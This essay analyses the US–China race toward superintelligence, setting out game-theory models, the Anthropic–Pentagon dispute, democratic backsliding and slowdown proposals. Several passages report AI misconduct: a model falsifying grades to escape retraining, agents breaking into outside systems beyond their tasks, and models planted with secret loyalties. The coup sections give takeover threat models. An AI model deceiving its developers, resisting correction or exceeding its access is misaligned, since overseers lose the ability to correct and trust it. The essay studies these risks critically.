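A rational government could knowingly accept a risk of human extinction. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain military dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would hold back if it thought its own risk of losing control was 25 percent, or if inspections convinced it that the chance of China going ahead was only 5 percent.

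*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models this kind of choice as a game. Two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated course without knowing the other's choice, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. The first receives a payoff of A and the other a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same course, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than one-half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which includes the risks of misuse, war and loss of control.

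Suppose one country expects the other to be cautious. If it is cautious too, its expected payoff is 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, its expected payoff is (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other gives:

gain from accelerating = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Mutual caution is stable if this gain is negative, which means that c must be larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating is then worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 before subtracting the shared loss, c. If each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe, a government that thinks acceleration adds a 5 percent chance of catastrophe will put c at 10, while one that thinks it adds 20 percent will put c at 40.

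| This country's choice | The other country's choice | This country's payoff, 5% chance of catastrophe | This country's payoff, 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 60 | 60 |
| Acceleration | Caution | 74 | 44 |
| Caution | Acceleration | 26 | −4 |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | 50 | 20 |

At 5 percent, a country does better by accelerating, whether its rival is cautious (74 instead of 60) or accelerates too (50 instead of 26). Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although they would each have got 60 if both had been cautious. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. At 20 percent, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gets only 44 instead of 60, so neither has a reason to abandon mutual caution. With these numbers, the advantage of accelerating against a cautious rival disappears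 at 12 percent, where c reaches 24.

Caution also requires some confidence in the rival. Even if a country thinks acceleration adds a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, it should accelerate if it expects its rival to do so, because 20 is better than −4 and it bears the shared loss either way. If q is its estimate of the chance that the rival will be cautious, it should choose caution when q × c is greater than 24. The more a government fears losing control, the less confidence it needs. If it puts c at 40, it must be more than 60 percent confident that its rival will be cautious. If it thought acceleration added a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, c would be 100 and it would need only a little more than 24 percent confidence.

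This result depends on the assumption that a second country's acceleration adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing it. If the added danger lowered the second country's payoff by more than 24, that country would do better to stay cautious even while its rival raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with a game in which both racing and restraint are stable, but loss of control contributes less to that result. At first, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Mutual restraint becomes stable only when they also cut the value of racing alone to 3, because it may not bring dominance, and raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation has benefits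 of its own. Someone who rejected both of these later changes could accept their warnings about a mutual race and still want to race. But a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so the value they give to racing alone is probably too high.

An agreement is also harder to sustain when AGI is close, unless governments have become more afraid of it by then. In another version of the RAND game, the countries earn money from ordinary AI in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose each picks one course and sticks to it, and c is 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable provided that it earns a country about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 14 more per round.

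*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

### How a lead changes the choice

The countries in the RAND game are equals, so the game can't show what happens when one of them is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a gap in capability. Each country chooses between racing to superintelligence and pausing to take every precaution. A country that pauses can still win later, but it is more likely to win if it races. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets W less, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both countries lose C.

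The table shows how large C has to be before a country will pause. I used the paper's formulas and its settings for a race in which the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and the country with the greater capability is quite likely to win. A gap of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 in capability a country gains by racing.

| Country | C needed to pause if the other pauses | C needed to pause if the other races |
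|---|---|---|
| Either country, when they are level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The leader, with a gap of 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| The follower, with a gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the leader much more willing to pause, as the time argument predicts, but it makes the follower less willing. The follower will probably lose if both countries are careful, so it has more to gain from taking risks.

Suppose both governments consider a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe victory is good, so that C is 3. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower wins about 38 percent of the time, and 15 percent of its victories end in catastrophe, so the total risk is just under 6 percent. If the countries are level, they can either agree to pause, with no risk in this model, or race, with a risk of 15 percent. On these assumptions, a lead is safer than a race between equals but more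 dangerous than an agreement between equals.

The leader can make a pause more likely by making defeat less bad for the follower. If the follower expected losing to be worth half as much as winning (W = 0.5), it would join a pause once C reached 1.3 instead of 3.6. With C at 3, both countries would then pause. Amodei's proposal to offer adversaries a share of AI's benefits could have this effect if they believed the offer. Talk of permanent military superiority has the opposite effect, because it leads the follower to expect that losing would be intolerable.

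The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that pausing is perfectly safe, that both countries agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and that the race ends when one of them wins. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which organized a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control, which would make a pause more likely. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. But the beliefs of the people in power matter most. Trump called AI doom a "hoax" in September 2026, which suggests that he sees little danger in losing control, whatever researchers and voters think.

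### Is China racing?

American restraint can prevent a race only if China is not already racing as hard as it can. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that China is not. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He found no support for it in China's public statements or in the available evidence on its investments. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat.

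In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum looked for signs of a race and found few in either country. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many of their best models. The published weights are now weaker evidence against a race if Anthropic is right that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

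China does have ambitions in AI, however. In 2017, well before the current American argument about superintelligence, the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a leading global center of AI innovation by 2030. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used his announcement to argue that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. Chinese companies have also worked hard to copy American models and rent American chips.

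None of this proves that the Chinese government has decided to reach superintelligence first. A company can have that goal while its government cares more about factories, exports and political control. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy while the United States concentrates on frontier models. Beijing also told Chinese companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chips. A government that thought the next two years would decide everything would probably have wanted as many of them as it could get, although Beijing might also have been protecting its own chip industry for a longer contest. By the same reasoning, an American government determined to win would not have offered to sell the chips to China.

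The public evidence suggests that Chinese companies are determined not to fall far behind, and that their government supports them but hasn't started a crash program. A secret program is possible, but it would need a lot of compute, which China lacks. If this is right, the United States has some room to slow down without letting China win. But the contest can stay close even if China isn't racing for superintelligence, because companies seven months behind the leader put nearly as much pressure on it as companies trying to overtake it.

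### Does being far ahead help in negotiations?

Anthropic's claim that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead is plausible, because a country that expects to lose may accept limits that bind both sides, and the leader has more to offer in return. But the follower must believe that the leader will keep its promises after it has won, when nobody can force it to. Rendall and colleagues also criticize Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States would want a safety regime, could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and could impose its terms on Beijing without unacceptable losses.

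The history of nuclear weapons offers mixed evidence on whether one country's lead helps or hinders agreement on arms control. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads, the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. But the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments less than a year earlier. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were much closer to equal.

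After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a U.S.-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper.

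The United States was probably less than a year ahead at the time, so the two governments did not need a large American lead to start talking. The announcement followed a summer in which American AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. This fits Amodei's earlier view that evidence of danger might lead China to cooperate, but the governments were also negotiating about trade at the same summit, so the AI incidents may not have been the main reason they agreed to talk. A dialogue is also much easier to agree on than a limit on research, where Anthropic would expect a lead to matter most.

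Even a modest channel for reporting incidents could be useful. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick message would give them something to check before they retaliated, though it would not prove that the break-in was an accident.

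Critics say the policies that protect a lead make deeper cooperation harder. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing encourages secrecy and hinders joint safety research. Chip controls give Washington leverage, since American chips supply much of China's compute, but only if it is willing to relax them in return for safety measures. Relaxing them would shorten the lead, and Anthropic recommends tightening them instead.

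Countries can sometimes cooperate without either giving up an advantage. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries have the same reason to share alignment methods, because none of them gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. Sharing these methods would also signal that the United States wanted to avoid a race.

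Limits on development would need verification that the other side is complying. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because large data centers are easy to see, and inspectors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further evidence. They draw on research suggesting that arms control works best when the economy does not depend on a weapon and it is easy to tell apart from civilian technology. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, but admit that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

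The first condition already looks doubtful. Companies now develop their most capable models as commercial products, and the same chips can serve customers or run automated AI research. A satellite can show that a data center exists and roughly how much power it uses. But inspectors would need the company's records to find out whether it has slowed its research, and those records would also contain much of what a rival would want to copy.

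## Would a country that leads in AI stay democratic?

A free press, courts and elections can make AI developers more careful only while those institutions still work. If the United States led the world in AI but stopped being a democracy on the way, it would lose this check on developers, and its lead would no longer keep the strongest AI out of a dictator's hands. The new regime might have plenty of time and leverage, but nobody outside it could make it use them for safety.

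Supporters of a democratic lead know about this danger, and Amodei put democracies second on his list of those who might use AI to seize power. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race to superintelligence, also warn that winning it could undermine democracy at home.

### Why rulers need other people

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave some of the credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders halfheartedly.

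Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by making rulers less dependent on other people. According to the paper's summary, even dictators today need personnel to use force and civil servants to run the government. AI that could fly drones, read intercepted messages and process arrests would let a ruler do without many of them. AI could also weaken strikes, because economic production may no longer depend on people (Wiblin 2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*).

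Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a coup needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI did the work of all but 50 of them, the chance would be 0.99⁵⁰, or 61 percent. Real soldiers and officials watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and a coup can survive a few refusals. But plotters who need fewer people are still much more likely to succeed.

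### How alignment can help a dictator

A coup of this kind works only if the AI does what the plotters want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes this point about AGI in general. Operators can't use a system to carry out their plans, including setting up a totalitarian dictatorship, unless it is aligned well enough for them to control. This looks like a dilemma, since misaligned AGI might take over by itself and aligned AGI might help its owners take over. The paper concludes that it is a tradeoff whose severity depends on the circumstances and needs empirical study, and that argument alone can't prove it inescapable.

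The tradeoff isn't inescapable, partly because developers can choose what to align a model to. A company could train a model to follow its users' lawful instructions and to refuse to help anybody seize power. The model would do what its developer intended but be useless to a general attempting a coup. However, this gives no protection against the developer's own leaders, who could train a different model for themselves.

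Refusal can also conflict with control. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, falsified grades that could have helped train future models to stop refusing tasks such as mass surveillance. Someone who fears dictatorship may sympathize with the model's aim, but developers can't correct a model that deceives them whenever it disapproves of their plans. A model that refused openly and then let its developers retrain it would be easier to control, but it would stop a coup only if the plotters had no time to retrain it.

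A human coup could also lead to the loss of control that alignment is supposed to prevent. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. Systems with aims of their own would then have a very good opportunity to pursue them.

### Routes to a coup, and safeguards

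Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the people most likely to attempt a coup with such AI, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to him alone. An executive or engineer could give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it appears to serve its buyer but really serves the person who trained it. Tests might not reveal this, for the same reason they may not reveal misalignment, and a model that helped train its successors might pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan better than anyone who might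 oppose them.

Wiblin distinguishes three kinds of takeover: a military coup, a takeover by a private group that builds its own AI-controlled forces, and a gradual takeover in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The gradual kind may be the hardest to stop, because each step can look legal and nobody has to give an order as plainly wrong as one to shoot at a crowd.

Davidson and colleagues propose three safeguards for AI projects and three for governments. By late 2026 the United States had parts of most of them in place.

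| Proposed safeguard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse | Some companies have such rules, but Anthropic lost its military contracts over two of them |
| AI projects audit their models for secret loyalties | Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but their accord sets no standard tests |
| AI projects share frontier models with several groups | Companies sell access widely but often keep their best models to themselves for months |
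| Governments adopt principles for their own use of AI | The Pentagon wants to be able to use AI for "all lawful uses" |
| Governments increase oversight of frontier projects | California requires safety plans and incident reports, while the main federal bill is still pending |
| Governments buy critical AI from several independent providers | The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for its classified systems |

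The last safeguard, using models from several companies, seems the furthest along. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. If one company's model had a secret loyalty, the others might help expose it. But having several suppliers offers little protection against a president who gives them all the same improper order, especially if a company has to accept every lawful use to get a contract.

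### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic lost its government contracts in a dispute that is the clearest test so far of who sets limits on a democratic government's use of AI. The company had supplied Claude for classified government networks since 2024. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The government can exclude companies with this designation from defense contracts. It usually applies the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

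Anthropic's stated reasons, quoted by Harris and Cho, are that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic sued in two courts, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it also argued that the Department contradicted itself by requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

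According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the government fears that undisclosed restrictions based on a company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described the restrictions more broadly than Anthropic does. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), from the partisan website Freedom Bunker, quotes an interview in which he said that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, and that most of the Pentagon's suppliers need to do such work.

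Each side has won in one court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one of the two designations was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable fear of harm, not hostile intent. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms.

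The judges also considered how little anyone understands these models. Neomi Rao, in the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Amodei says much the same about all frontier models. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its special version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Karen Henderson, who dissented, saw no evidence of malice and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

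On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, supported the request and warned that the ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor," according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant one.

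The government's argument here is stronger than its critics often allow. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Davidson and colleagues list such executives among the likely plotters. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change how the AI behaves. It also needs to know before an operation starts whether the AI will take part.

But "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. Some kinds of surveillance have never needed a ban because they would have taken too many analysts, and AI removes that obstacle. Officers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. If AI takes over their work, someone must decide whether it will refuse such orders too, and a supplier that saw Anthropic lose its contracts may prefer a model that never refuses.

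Anthropic survived the dispute. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude, and the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that the company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November. But a supplier can withhold only its own product, so Anthropic's refusal did not limit what the Pentagon does with other companies' models. Only legislators and courts can set limits that apply to every product the government buys.

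### How democratic is the United States?

Those limits depend on institutions that have recently weakened, according to V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and legislatures to check the executive. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th place to 51st out of 179. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) now classifies it as an electoral democracy, no longer a liberal one.

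The largest decline was in the legislature's ability to constrain the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61. The score for the courts fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. This counts against Condoleezza Rice's argument, which relies on congressional hearings. Congress did question AI companies in 2026, but restraining a president who wants to misuse AI is a different task, and V-Dem's experts now think Congress is unlikely to investigate even illegal conduct by the executive. A president evidently doesn't need AI to get rid of people who might refuse him, since Nord and colleagues report that Trump dismissed independent inspectors general at 17 or more agencies and removed senior defense and justice officials who were not personally loyal to him.

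For most of its data, V-Dem asks experts on each country to score features such as censorship or judicial independence. Typically at least five experts score each feature, and a statistical model combines their answers. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score, so the country's exact rank is uncertain, but the whole range is well below the previous year's 0.75. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789, only 36 show a larger one-year drop than the American one.

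Critics doubt that experts can judge democracy reliably. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic even where countries had not changed. V-Dem's researchers disputed this in a reply. According to Pew Research Center, Freedom House's rival index also relies on experts, so agreement between the two indexes wouldn't settle the question. The tone of V-Dem's report may add to critics' doubts, since it says that Trump's government is dismantling American democracy at unprecedented speed.

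Some of the evidence, however, does not depend on experts' impressions. The dismissals are on record, and so are the 225 executive orders that Trump signed in 2025, compared with 49 laws that Congress passed. The objective evidence on the other side includes the 2026 midterms, in which the president's party lost both houses of Congress. Little and Meng would look for such a loss in a working democracy. Staffan Lindberg, the V-Dem Institute's founding director, had called the midterms "a critical test," according to the institute. V-Dem's figures for 2025 still reflect the 2024 vote, because it scores elections only in the years when they take place.

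### Is the danger greater in China?

Supporters of an American lead can reply that AI is more dangerous where these checks are already missing. V-Dem gives China one of the lowest democracy scores in the world, and a Chinese company could hardly sue the army over its terms of use, let alone win in one of two courts. Even the Communist Party has sometimes had to deal with people who refuse orders. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Party had to find other officers. If it had obedient AI, it might not need to find willing officers.

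The comparison is fair, and it is a good reason to prefer that the United States, rather than China, should have the strongest AI. But it mostly concerns who controls AI. It supports the claim about alignment and control only through the institutions argument, and then only if the institutions last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader without working checks has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and that democratic checks cut this to 10 percent. If r is the chance that the checks fail before AI becomes dangerous, the democratic leader's risk is:

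10% + (r × 10%)

If r is 30 percent, the risk is 13 percent, still clearly better than 20 percent. American democracy can therefore weaken a good deal and keep some of its advantage. The advantage would disappear only if the checks were certain to fail or did nothing for safety in the first place.

However, the effort to stay ahead may raise r. Forethought's main worry about merging the American AI projects was that it would concentrate too much power. If a merger raised r from 10 to 50 percent, the risk of losing control would rise from 11 to 15 percent. The longer lead would have to reduce the risk by more than four percentage points to make up for this, and the country would also be much more likely to become a dictatorship.

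## When lead and safety conflict, which should come first?

A government can't always have both a longer lead and safer AI. If it makes its companies slow down, it may lower the chance of losing control of AI but raise the chance that an authoritarian government takes the lead. Slowing down is worth it if:

fall in the chance of losing control × harm of losing control > rise in the chance of an authoritarian lead × harm of that lead

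An authoritarian lead here means one in which the government keeps control of its AI, so a Chinese lead that ended in a loss of control would count on the left side.

### Two advisers, two answers

Suppose two advisers, Alice and Ben, are considering a one-year slowdown. Both score the harm of losing control at 100 and the harm of an authoritarian lead at 50. All the numbers are invented.

| | Alice | Ben |
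|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control, without and with the slowdown | 20%, 10% | 3%, 2% |
| Harm avoided | 10% × 100 = 10 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
| Chance of an authoritarian lead, without and with the slowdown | 10%, 15% | 10%, 25% |
| Harm added | 5% × 50 = 2.5 | 15% × 50 = 7.5 |
| Advice | Slow down | Keep going |

Alice and Ben disagree about both dangers, but with these numbers only their disagreement about control determines whether they support the slowdown. If Alice accepted Ben's view of how much the slowdown would hurt the lead, she would still recommend it, by 10 to 7.5. If she instead accepted his view of the risk of losing control, she would oppose it, by 2.5 to 1.

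Only an extreme view of the harms would change either answer. Ben would have to think losing control was more than 15 times as bad as an authoritarian lead. Some people do think so, because extinction would end every future generation, whereas a dictatorship might eventually fall. Alice would have to think an authoritarian lead was more than twice as bad as losing control, which is hard to believe if losing control could kill everyone, including the people the dictatorship would oppress.

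Alice also believes a one-year slowdown would halve the danger. Someone who put the danger at 90 percent but thought the slowdown would reduce it only to 89 percent would expect as little benefit from it as Ben does.

A slowdown could even make a loss of control more likely if it put a less careful country in front. Suppose the United States has a 90 percent chance of leading and China 10 percent, and that an American leader has a 10 percent chance of losing control and a Chinese leader 20 percent. The total risk is 11 percent. Now suppose a slowdown halves the American leader's risk to 5 percent but doubles the chance of a Chinese lead to 20 percent. The total risk falls by only about a quarter, to 8 percent. If the slowdown raised the chance of a Chinese lead above 40 percent, the total risk would be higher than before. So even someone who cares only about control has a reason not to give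 up too much of the lead, if Chinese developers would still be less careful once they were ahead.

### Putting the lead first

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also argues that China would benefit from American restrictions, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports. Trump has called AI doom a hoax, so he presumably thinks a slowdown would do almost nothing for safety. If so, even a tiny loss of lead is enough for him to reject one, and his conclusion depends heavily on whether he is right about the danger.

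At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." His concern was mainly economic, though he also accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. That May, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous enough. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

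Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has come closest to saying that falling behind is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In January 2026 he issued a strategy for speeding up the military's use of AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes its instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy's main projects must report progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months (Department of War, 2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying "Speed wins; speed dominates" and reports that he said the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks.

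Hegseth was talking about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not how quickly companies should build more powerful AI. Soldiers may reasonably use a tool that sometimes fails, as long as they know roughly how often it fails and can switch it off. That reasoning doesn't cover a system that nobody can switch off. Soldiers also learn a tool's failure rate from the kind of testing that Hegseth wants to speed through.

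Other parts of the administration's policy are more careful. A national security memo from Trump requires military AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

A slowdown in research also need not slow down the armed forces. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) calls a lead of a few months militarily almost meaningless, because armed forces take years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage. The Pentagon could spend a slowdown learning to use the models it already has. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, called slowing down "unilateral disarmament." But a slowdown would not take away the department's AI platform, which up to two million people a week now use, according to the same remarks.

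Supporters of speed can make a better argument than Stanley's without denying that AI is dangerous. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk. The team argued that a decisive advantage could matter so much that the country can't wait for the right laws, and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. This is a good argument if people can correct the mistakes an imperfect strategy leads to, but a permanent mistake might leave no chance to improve the strategy.

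### Slowing down while keeping the lead

Amodei wants to keep the lead but still slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says two developments persuaded him that a slowdown was needed. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and progress had been drastically faster since about that summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He worries that in six to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

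He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He therefore believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong," if developers used the time for alignment.

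According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei would also use the time for interpretability, better tests and what he calls operational excellence. Operational excellence means fixing ordinary weaknesses in how companies monitor models, manage data and isolate the environments where models run. Companies could probably make progress on this fairly quickly because it requires no scientific breakthrough, and that progress would make incidents like the one at Hugging Face less likely. How much a year would achieve in alignment research is harder to predict, and Amodei gives little evidence for saying "greatly".

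His plan has three steps, which companies and governments can take in any order.

- Each frontier company admits *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with the same continuing access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
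- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid parts of such an agreement, so governments would have to provide limited exemptions.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the risk that those governments would cheat.

Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence that it was safe in specified ways before deploying it or developing it further. The pace of development would depend partly on how well the safety work went, so a company that found a good safety method sooner could proceed sooner.

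In terms of the inequality, Amodei expects the chance of losing control to fall sharply and hopes to keep the chance of an authoritarian lead about the same. To prevent such a lead, he would deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, protect models from theft and act against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

But a year or two is longer than the American lead of about seven months. Chinese developers rely partly on copying, so they would slow down somewhat too. If they lost half a month for every month the Americans gave up, a one-year slowdown would use up six months of the lead, and a two-year slowdown would use up 12. The United States would still be slightly ahead after one year, but to slow down for two years without falling behind, it would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

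An industry-wide slowdown would also benefit Anthropic commercially in one respect, because a leading company has less to lose from it than one trying to catch up. The plan may still be good, but companies that are behind have reason to ask who would set the limits.

### Stopping by treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, including the people who built it. They propose an international treaty under which monitors would supervise every large collection of AI chips. They suggest making it illegal to run even nine of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Countries would have to be willing to destroy a data center that broke the rules.

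The inequality helps explain why they don't settle for pacing. If the danger is close to certain and the solution is decades away, a year's delay would hardly reduce the danger, but a long stop would reduce it a great deal. If the treaty worked, it would also stop China, so the United States would not have to worry about falling behind.

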